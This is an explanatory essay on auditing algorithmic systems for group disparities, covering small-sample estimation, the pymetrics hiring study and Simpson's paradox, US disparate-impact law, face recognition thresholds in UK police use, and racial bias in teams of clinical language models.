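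Herlihy and colleagues use a regression that pulls a group's estimate toward those of similar groups instead of toward the overall average. An estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can draw on results for other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80, and on clinical facts such as earlier hospital visits. The regression also has a term for each exact combination, which a penalty keeps at zero unless the data supports including it.

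They tested this by drawing samples of 5,000 from about 74,000 hospital admissions and comparing the estimates with the rates in the full data. The regression was much more accurate than the raw rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two classical shrinkage methods gave point estimates that were almost as good, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on the particular regression.

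*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach, modeling each group's error rate as the sum of a shared level, an effect for each attribute, and an effect for the combination of attributes. It estimates from the data how much each kind of effect varies and shrinks the raw rates accordingly. It chooses the amount of shrinkage using Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that predicts how far the adjusted rates will be from the unknown true rates.

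SureMap can also combine audits from several organizations that use the same model. They need to share only each group's average and size, not individual records. Khodak and colleagues tested this on an income-prediction model trained on Californians and audited in 50 other states and territories. In a typical state, SureMap's error was half that of the raw rates, and it was higher in only two. On speech recognition, its error was smaller by a factor of 2 to 3.5 in every test. Data from even one other organization helped. For an organization working alone, SureMap was clearly more accurate than the other methods on hospital and census data, but on speech it did about as well as a simpler shrinkage method.

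In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 kinds of task from a tenth of the questions, about 27 for each kind. The raw accuracy rates were typically off by 8.2 points, and shrinking them toward a common average barely helped. Adding data on how often earlier models answered each question correctly and on how the tasks were organized reduced the error to 5.9 points. This suggests that pooling works best when the auditor knows something relevant about each group, though kinds of task may behave differently from groups of people.

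Kawano and colleagues also show that smoothing does not correct for a skewed sample. In a set of chatbot conversations, they doubled the chance of sampling a response that users had rejected. The resulting bias did not shrink as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals missed the true value far more than 5% of the time. An audit based on complaints would have the same problem.

Auditors can also use unlabeled cases, which have no recorded outcome. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) estimates the missing outcomes from the scores of several models. On hospital records, this cut the error of subgroup estimates by a factor of 5.3 for sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age, compared with using labeled cases alone. But it applies the same relationship between scores and outcomes to every group, so it could miss a group where that relationship differs, which is often what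 an auditor wants to find. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) warns that an earlier method of this type can give very precise but wrong estimates when its assumptions fail, and proposes one that doesn't rely on those assumptions.

### When pooling smooths away a real gap

Khodak and colleagues warn that SureMap's estimates lean toward less disparity, which could make a model look fairer than it is. The risk is greatest for a small group whose problem does not show up in related groups. Microsoft's 2017 results in *Gender Shades* illustrate this. The product made no errors on lighter-skinned men, so adding its error rates for lighter-skinned women (1.7%) and darker-skinned men (6.0%) gives a predicted rate of 7.7% for darker-skinned women, but the measured rate was 20.8%.

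Buolamwini and Gebru's test set included about 270 darker-skinned women, which puts the standard error at 2.5 points, so a good shrinkage method would leave the 20.8% error rate almost unchanged. With only eight such women, the standard error would have been about 14 points, and the method would probably have moved the estimate most of the way to 7.7%. That would be a sensible guess given so little data, but it would hide most of the problem the audit was looking for.

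A smoothing method can improve average accuracy and the estimates for most groups while making the estimate for one unusual group worse. In SureMap's tests on census data, most of the gain came from the shared level and the single-attribute effects. An auditor using such a method should therefore report the raw rate and the number of cases next to each smoothed estimate, with an interval, and collect more data on any group whose raw and smoothed rates differ widely.

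Herlihy and colleagues suggest testing whether attributes have a combined effect beyond their separate ones by checking whether a regression fits better with terms for their combinations. They applied this test to five commercial speech recognition systems, using 4,282 recordings of Black and white men and women. When they treated every recording as independent, they found strong evidence of a combined effect of race and gender. But the recordings came from only 105 speakers, and one person's recordings tend to have similar error rates. When they averaged the results for each speaker, the separate effects of race and gender remained, but the evidence for a combined effect disappeared. They caution that there may still be a combined effect that 105 speakers are too few to reveal.

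## How pooling data hides disparities in hiring audits

Auditors of hiring software can get large samples by pooling applicants for many different jobs, but a tool that disadvantages a group in some jobs may then look fair overall. This happened with pymetrics, a company whose own analysis had found no disparity large enough to prompt legal scrutiny.

### The four-fifths rule

In the United States, the usual yardstick for hiring is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. It is a version of demographic parity:

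impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

A ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for a substantially lower selection rate. Auditors also test whether chance could explain the difference:

z = (s1 − s2) / √[p × (1 − p) × (1/n1 + 1/n2)]

Here s1 and s2 are the two groups' selection rates, n1 and n2 are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. A z of 1.96 or more is significant at the 5% level.

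Suppose an employer selects 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.75. With 100 applicants in each group, z is 0.15 / 0.071 = 2.1, so the result meets both conditions for adverse impact. With 40 in each group, z is 0.15 / 0.112 = 1.3, and chance could explain the gap. At these rates, the employer would need about 86 applicants in each group for the difference to be significant.

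The four-fifths rule compares groups' selection rates without considering qualifications. A ratio below 0.8 is therefore a reason to investigate, and a ratio above 0.8 doesn't prove that the selection was fair.

### The pymetrics study

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) analyzes 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5.

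Bommasani and colleagues didn't see the employers' final decisions. They treated a missing recommendation as a rejection because positions drew 2,404 applications on average, and few employers could review that many by hand.

The table shows the pooled results and the results by position. The last two columns use a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for testing many positions.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact, uncorrected | Positions with adverse impact, corrected | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
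|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 136 of 772 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 75 of 883 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 46 of 748 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 17 of 877 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Every group passes the four-fifths rule in the pooled data. The difference between Black and white applicants' selection rates is far too large to be chance (z is about 41), but their ratio is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 82 showed adverse impact on Black applicants. These were popular positions, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. The corresponding figure for Asian applicants was 18.5%.

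Bommasani and colleagues calculate that if the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications would have succeeded, an average gap of 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, another 29,320 of 115,317 applications would have succeeded, a gap of 25 points.

Grouping the positions by occupation still hid most of the adverse impact. In computer and mathematical jobs, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact. The ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, for both Black applicants (in 8 positions) and Asian applicants (in 10).

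Splitting applicants by sex alone showed adverse impact on women in only 17 positions. But splitting them by both race and sex showed that 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, and 35.4% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact on Black men.

### How solid the finding is

Chance probably does not explain the results by position. The method slightly exaggerates gaps because it compares rates with the highest one measured, but it flagged only 4 positions for white applicants. Bommasani and colleagues add that the uncorrected counts may matter just as much in law, since an agency can investigate an employer over a single position.

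Missing data is a bigger weakness. Race is missing for 59.8% of applicants, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask, and the researchers had no names to infer it from. They expect their results to understate the total adverse impact, because they couldn't count affected applicants who didn't report their race and couldn't test positions where fewer than 30 applicants did. That expectation is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low, depending on how the missing applicants and positions differ from the rest.

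Many of the positions may also fall outside US law. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, 54% gave no country, and the most common city was London.

The pooled figures agree with pymetrics' own analysis, so the dispute is over whether pooling was appropriate. Bommasani and colleagues call pooling "an improper, or at minimum an incomplete, interpretation" of federal guidance, which concerns individual employers and jobs. An earlier outside audit, which pymetrics funded, examined only seven models, compared with 555 in the newer dataset. It found that the company constrained the models during training to avoid adverse impact. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

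The study doesn't establish why the disparities arose. In an interview with Smith (2026) in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guessed that some behavior in the games acts as a proxy for race. She also noted that the models learn from each firm's current employees, who may not be diverse. The researchers had no data on job performance, so they can't tell whether the models picked better workers or whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well, and both questions matter in court.

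### Why the pooled figures looked fair

Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out when data are pooled. Suppose a tool recommends 70% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for finance jobs. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two kinds of job, the pooled rate is 60% for both groups. Bana told Smith that the team found roughly this pattern.

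The published figures support only a milder version of this. Closing the gaps in the 82 positions would have raised the pooled rate for Black applicants from 52.5% to about 60%, above the white rate of 58.3%, so something in the other positions must have offset part of the disparity. Black applicants may have had many small advantages there, or they may have applied more often to positions where the models recommended most people. Large gaps favoring Black applicants probably weren't the cause, since only four positions showed adverse impact on white applicants.

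Differences in where people apply can hide a disparity even if every job has one. Here is an invented example:

| | White applicants | Recommended | Black applicants | Recommended | Black rate / white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 300 | 240 (80%) | 900 | 540 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Finance | 700 | 280 (40%) | 100 | 30 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 1,000 | 520 (52%) | 1,000 | 570 (57%) | 1.10 |

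Black applicants are hired at a lower rate for each job but at a higher rate overall, because most of them applied for the job that was easier to get. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

### Berkeley admissions

Simpson's paradox can also create an apparent disparity that disappears when an auditor splits the data. In the best-known case, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied to its graduate programs for fall 1973. The impact ratio for women was just under 0.8. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell examined the figures by department in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975). These are the results for the six largest departments:

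| Department | Men who applied | Admitted | Women who applied | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments. Only department A fails the four-fifths rule, with an impact ratio of 0.75 for men (z = 4.2). The overall gap arose because just over half of the men applied to A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, while only 7% of the women did.

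An auditor can summarize such data without mixing the departments by calculating how many women each department would have admitted if it had accepted women at its overall rate, then adding up the results. For department A, that is 64.4% of 108, or about 70 women. The total for all six departments is 542 women, but they admitted 557.

### Choosing the level of aggregation

Splitting the pymetrics data by position revealed a disparity, while splitting the Berkeley data by department removed one, so an auditor can't simply choose the level that shows the largest or smallest gap. It is better to compare applicants at the level where decisions are made. Berkeley's departments chose their own students, and pymetrics' clients recruited for each position separately, so a fair comparison is between people who applied to the same department or for the same position.

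This guide works only if there is no suspicion of bias in how people end up in different departments or jobs. If a recruitment website steers women toward low-paying jobs, comparing women with men who applied for the same job will hide the steering. Similarly, Bickel and colleagues largely cleared Berkeley's admissions committees, but thought that upbringing and schooling had steered women toward crowded fields with less funding. The pooled data still showed a real gap in women's admission to graduate school, even though the departments hadn't caused it.

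Splitting by position also leaves some positions with too few applicants to test. An auditor can use the Berkeley calculation to add up the differences between actual and expected selections across many small positions. Gaps in opposite directions still cancel out in that total, so the auditor should also list the results for every position large enough to test separately.

A job seeker may care most about the combined result of all their applications. Pymetrics reuses a person's game results for up to 330 days, so someone who does badly can lose chances at several employers. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied to four positions got no recommendations. If each position had independently turned down 41.8% of applicants, the average for the whole dataset, the figure would have been about 3%. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people,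 got no recommendations.

The researchers attribute the excess to employers' reliance on one vendor. They compare their results with an experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, such total rejections were about as common as they would be if employers decided independently. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the experiment's designers made the invented résumés equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even unconnected employers would tend to reject the same weak candidates.

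### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses software to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor computes selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool produces scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

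The city's rules set no passing mark and require no significance test. They also allow an audit to use pooled data from several employers. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. In an example from the official guidance, a vendor gives an auditor data from multiple employers, and Bommasani and colleagues say the sample calculation appears to merge all of it.

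An audit that pools data across positions would have missed the disparities at pymetrics. Even when applicants were grouped by both race and sex, the lowest pooled impact ratio among the eight main groups was 0.89, for Asian women. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact for each position.

Many employers publish no audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This doesn't show that the other employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered, and outsiders usually can't tell whether they use any. The published audits are also a poor guide to hiring software in general, since an employer with an embarrassing result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

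The city has done little to find violations. A December 2025 audit by the New York state comptroller found that the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, 75% went to the wrong place. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

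### US policy on disparate impact

The four-fifths rule helps enforce the legal doctrine of disparate impact, which the federal government now opposes. Under this doctrine, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a group, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. The doctrine dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991.

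In a disparate-impact case, the worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports. In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded parts of its disparate-impact rules for federally funded programs. In June 2026, its Office of Legal Counsel declared the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office argues that the guidelines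 make employers liable regardless of intent and so push them to make race-based decisions. It cites the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did best. According to the opinion, courts should presume that tests and other selection procedures are job-related.

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain, and that existing civil rights law is one of the few tools for holding anyone accountable. Her point applies to pymetrics because nobody has shown that the company intended to disadvantage anyone, and a law limited to intentional discrimination would probably not cover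 the disparities.

The Office of Legal Counsel regards even race-neutral changes as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a vendor could break the law by adjusting a model until it passes the four-fifths rule.

The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end claims by private parties or under state law. Job applicants are still suing the software company Workday over alleged discrimination by its tools, according to HR Dive. Plaintiffs in disparate-impact cases must tie a disparity to a specific practice, which is easier with figures for one position than with a vendor's pooled average.

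Federal agencies are withdrawing the rules that support such cases. OPM, the federal personnel office, has removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to rescind its own version in a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, but notes that such dates often slip. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan went to the White House for review. Rescission would remove the official method for showing that a test is job-related, but employers would still need to show it in court.

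In July 2026, the EEOC also voted 2-1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by race, sex and job category (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Those reports cover employees rather than applicants, so they could not have revealed the disparities at pymetrics. A separate EEOC proposal matters more for audits of hiring software because it would end the requirement to keep the records needed to analyze selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. Without those records, an auditor cannot calculate an impact ratio for any position.

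## When the tested system differs from the one in use

Pymetrics trained a separate model for each position, so its pooled figures did not describe any model that an employer used. An audit of a single system can also mislead, because its result applies to the threshold, population and configuration that the auditor tested, and any of these can change while the algorithm stays the same. Some face recognition tests show this by reporting each group's error rates at several thresholds.

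### One-to-one and one-to-many matching

The products tested in *Gender Shades* classified single faces as female or male, whereas face recognition software compares faces with each other. It turns each photograph into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score reaches a threshold, the software treats the two photographs as showing the same person.

One-to-one matching checks a claimed identity, as when a phone checks whether the person using it is its owner. Researchers call its false positives false matches and its false negatives false non-matches. A second attempt usually fixes a false non-match.

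One-to-many matching searches a whole database for the person in a photograph. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who aren't in the database that return somebody anyway. It depends on the size of the database, because every comparison is another chance of a false match:

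false positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − f)^N

Here f is the false match rate for one comparison and N is the number of photographs. Suppose that f is ten times as high for group B as for group A, and that each database contains only people from the group in question:

| Photographs in the database | Group A (f = 0.00003) | Group B (f = 0.0003) | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 2.7 points | 9.9 |
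| 1,000 | 3.0% | 25.9% | 23 points | 8.8 |
| 10,000 | 25.9% | 95.0% | 69 points | 3.7 |

The same algorithm at the same threshold produces a larger difference and a smaller ratio as the database grows. (The formula does not fit every product. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that some algorithms do not search by making N separate comparisons.)

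Investigators sometimes set no threshold and ask for the 50 most similar faces. Every search for someone who isn't in the database then returns false positives, so the false positive rate is 100% for every group and an audit of that rate finds no gap. The outcome then depends on how well people review the candidates.

### NIST's tests

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. With good-quality photographs, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian people and least common for Eastern Europeans. However, a number of algorithms from China had low false positive rates for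 East Asian faces, and some highly accurate one-to-many algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

Which groups had the most false negatives depended on the photographs. In US mugshots, Asian and American Indian people had the most and Black and white people had the fewest. In lower-quality pictures from border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the most. Grother and colleagues therefore advise anyone running a system to test their own algorithm on their own images. A result can also be unrepresentative if the audited firm picks the test sample.

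NIST still publishes results for each algorithm. Its tables, last updated in March 2025, list the highest and lowest false match rates among groups defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that group disparities remained in the newest one-to-one results, even though the leading algorithms had changed.

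NIST's false positive and false negative tables don't show a buyer the error rates that one system would have at one setting. For false positives, NIST uses high-quality portraits and sets each algorithm's threshold to produce 30 false matches per million comparisons overall. For false negatives, it uses airport photographs and a stricter threshold that produces 10 per million.

### Fairness measures that disagree

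NIST summarizes each algorithm's disparities in several ways, and these can rank the same systems differently. Here is an invented example with four groups:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| False matches per million comparisons, by group | 1, 10, 10, 10 | 3, 3, 3, 15 |
| Highest rate / lowest rate | 10 | 5 |
| Highest rate / average rate | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Average gap between two groups / average rate | 0.6 | 1.0 |

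X looks less fair on the first measure, and Y looks less fair on the other two. X has one group with unusually few false matches, while Y has one group with unusually many. An auditor worried about people being disproportionately harmed would probably be more concerned about Y.

Researchers have tried to find one measure that avoids such conflicts. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022) found that two earlier proposals each failed some of its criteria, and proposed a third, based on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It also recommended reporting the groups and their sizes alongside the new measure, because a tester could choose groups that make the result look better. According to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a 2024 international standard calls for error rates by group but does not prescribe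 a single summary measure.

Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* compares 19 measures under varied conditions and finds that they can lead to different conclusions and that the right choice depends on the type of bias. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, says the research by Fime, a testing company, and its academic partners shows why no single measure is reliable. A certificate that gives one summary number therefore reveals little unless it also gives the groups' error rates and the threshold.

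### The UK police database

UK police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database to identify someone in images such as CCTV or doorbell footage. They make about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The search software was version 5.5 of an algorithm from Cognitec.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this version with 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups. It made 3,513 searches for people in this set and 3,914 for people not in it.

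| Threshold | True positives, everyone | False positives, white | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

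At 0.80, the false positive rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people. That ratio is unreliable because the white rate of 0.04% has an equally large standard error, as would happen if all the false positives came from one volunteer. The difference of more than five percentage points is much more reliable. At 0.70, the ratio was only 4.4, but the difference was 39 percentage points.

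The highest setting, 0.90, eliminated false positives but left a different disparity, in missed matches. The system found 97.9% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91.3% of the white people and 86.9% of the Black people. A false positive can make an innocent person in the database a suspect, while a missed match can leave an offender unidentified.

The table also shows why auditors should use one threshold for everyone if the operator does. Suppose a researcher applied 0.80 to white women and 0.90 to Black women. The false positive rates would be 0.1% and 0.0%, so the disparity would seem to have disappeared. But police using 0.80 for everyone would get false positives in 9.9% of searches for Black women who weren't in the database. In 2019, Grother and colleagues criticized most academic studies for adjusting thresholds in this way, and *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via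 Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports that most still use a separate threshold for each group.

The test population also differed from the real one. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match recent arrests, their share fell to 9%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the searches can matter more than the algorithm's bias. But Black women made up only about 1% of those arrests, so they were still heavily overrepresented among the false candidates.

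The rate of false positives also depends on who is in the database. If its 19 million photographs have the same mix as those arrests, it has about 190,000 of Black women and 13 million of white men, compared with about 30,000 of each in the test. False positives would probably be more common than in the test for both groups, but the increase could be much larger for white men. The laboratory's results are strong evidence that the algorithm treats groups differently, but they don't measure the gap in actual searches.

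### The police response

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

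That is a large loss if most of the missing matches were correct, but the figures count every search that returned a candidate, whether or not it was the right person. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the true positive rate only from 99.0% to 91.9%. The steeper fall in police use could mean that many of the lost candidates were wrong, or that correct matches score lower with CCTV images than with the laboratory's clear photographs. The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold the police were using. The Home Office said that the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, a rate that high required a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

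The Home Office published the results on December 4, 2025, about 15 months after police chiefs had learned of the bias. The data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, heard about it only the week before. In the office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called the delay in telling it disappointing. The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, knew of no harm in any individual case but attributed this to luck rather than design.

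The Home Office's main defense is that a trained operator and an investigating officer review every possible match, and that police need other evidence before acting. The laboratory tested only the algorithm, so its figures don't show how well these safeguards work. Human review probably prevents many mistakes, but Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people are often poor at comparing faces and that their accuracy can vary with the race and sex of the face.

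Cognitec has since released newer versions and told Biometric Update that upgrades since version 5.5 had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office instead bought an algorithm from another company, Idemia, and planned to begin operational tests in early 2026.

The laboratory tested the replacement on the same photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports no errors for any group at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on Idemia's scale. No setting in the Cognitec table combines a true positive rate of 100% with no false positives, which shows how much algorithms can differ. But the test included only 60 Black women. If 5% of Black women were prone to false matches, a sample of 60 would have about a 5% chance of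 including none of them.

Gaps reappeared outside that range. At 7727, where the overall true positive rate was 95%, the algorithm found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025), on the replacement, leaves open the possibility that police will change the settings later. If they do, the clean result might no longer apply.

### The Metropolitan Police test

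Two years earlier, the laboratory had tested software from the Japanese company NEC for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. In live use, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, used a list of 178,000 faces, more than ten times the usual length, to make false positives easier to detect. (NEC and Cognitec use different scales, so their thresholds are not comparable.)

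| Threshold | False positives among the volunteers |
|---|---|
| 0.64 or higher | None |
| 0.62 | One person |
| 0.60 | Seven people, with no significant difference between groups |
| 0.58 and 0.56 | Significantly more Black people than Asian or white people |

Mansfield judged the system equitable at a threshold of 0.60 and recommended that police set it no lower. The advice was sound because false positives were rare at that setting, about one in 6,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 10,000. But seven people are too few to show that the groups fare equally.

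The 2023 report also judged the NEC software equitable for searching still photographs, because it always ranked the right person first when the laboratory applied no threshold. Cognitec's algorithm would have passed that test too, since it ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The test covers only searches for people who are in the database. When the National Physical Laboratory searched for equal numbers of people from each group who were not in the database, Black women made up 20% of Cognitec's top-ranked false candidates and white men 13% with no threshold, and applying a threshold increased the imbalance. In Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, calls the 2023 test "a snapshot of a single version of a single system".

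### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The population can also change between an audit and use. Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, examined it with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw in 2025.

The city had trained the model on past investigations and excluded characteristics such as sex and nationality. Its first audit nevertheless found that the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The developers reweighted the training data, and in a new test on past cases the model wrongly flagged the two groups at about the same rate.

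In 2023, the city tried the corrected model on new applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women more often than men. It also did no better than the city's caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate, and Amsterdam ended the project.

One plausible explanation is that the people the city had investigated in the past differed from ordinary new applicants, so weights that balanced the errors in one population did not balance them in the other. Chance may also have contributed, because a short pilot produces few cases for each group. Amsterdam checked the results again before adopting the model permanently, and so found a problem that the second audit could not have revealed.

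### Teams of language models

Some clinical AI systems have several copies of a language model discuss a patient before settling on one decision. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether an audit of the single model still applies to such a team. They took 120 real emergency cases and varied only the patient's stated race. Teams of five copies rated how urgently each patient needed care, on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They tested five models and four team structures, including one in which every copy reads all the others' answers and one in which each copy reads only the previous answer.

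In all 20 combinations, the teams rated the Black versions as more urgent on average than the white ones, by 0.019 to 0.069 levels. A gap of 0.05 is equivalent to a one-level difference in one case out of 20. Rating Black patients as more urgent can delay care for other patients who need it as much.

Comparing accuracy by race would have missed this, because each model's average error against the hospital's own ratings differed by at most 0.034 levels between the Black and white versions. But a paired test of the single models would have caught it. Changing the stated race changed 6.2% to 10.6% of the ratings they gave before any discussion, usually in the same direction.

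Wang and colleagues emphasize that every model had at least one team structure that increased its gap or left it unchanged. But their data offers little support for the idea that discussion generally worsens the bias. Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and team structure, the gap was 0.044 levels both before and after discussion. The changes in individual combinations may be mostly noise, since Mistral's gap ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 before discussion, when the structures did not yet differ. The more reliable finding is that discussion didn't remove the bias.

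The sex disparity is a better example of a problem that arises only within a team. The single models showed no sex disparity, and neither did the teams' final decisions. But when the copies communicated through a central member, a disparity in ordering scans appeared partway through the discussion. In all ten cases where the gap between the sexes changed, it moved in favor of men. That would be unlikely to happen by chance in a single planned test, but the study covered several kinds of care and several team structures, which makes a chance result more likely. The disparity also disappeared before the final decision, so it is unclear whether it would affect patients.

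Telling the team to be fair when it made its final decision barely changed the racial gap, and removing mentions of race at that stage also had little effect, because the members' earlier ratings already reflected race. Asking every member to correct its own bias increased the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Removing race from the case before any member saw it eliminated the gap with little change in accuracy. The experiment's design guaranteed that the gap would disappear, since the versions of each case differed only in the stated race, but real records can contain other clues to a patient's race. Wang and colleagues recommend running the complete system on each version of a case and comparing the final decisions, which tests the configuration that doctors would use.

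## When the recorded outcome is itself biased

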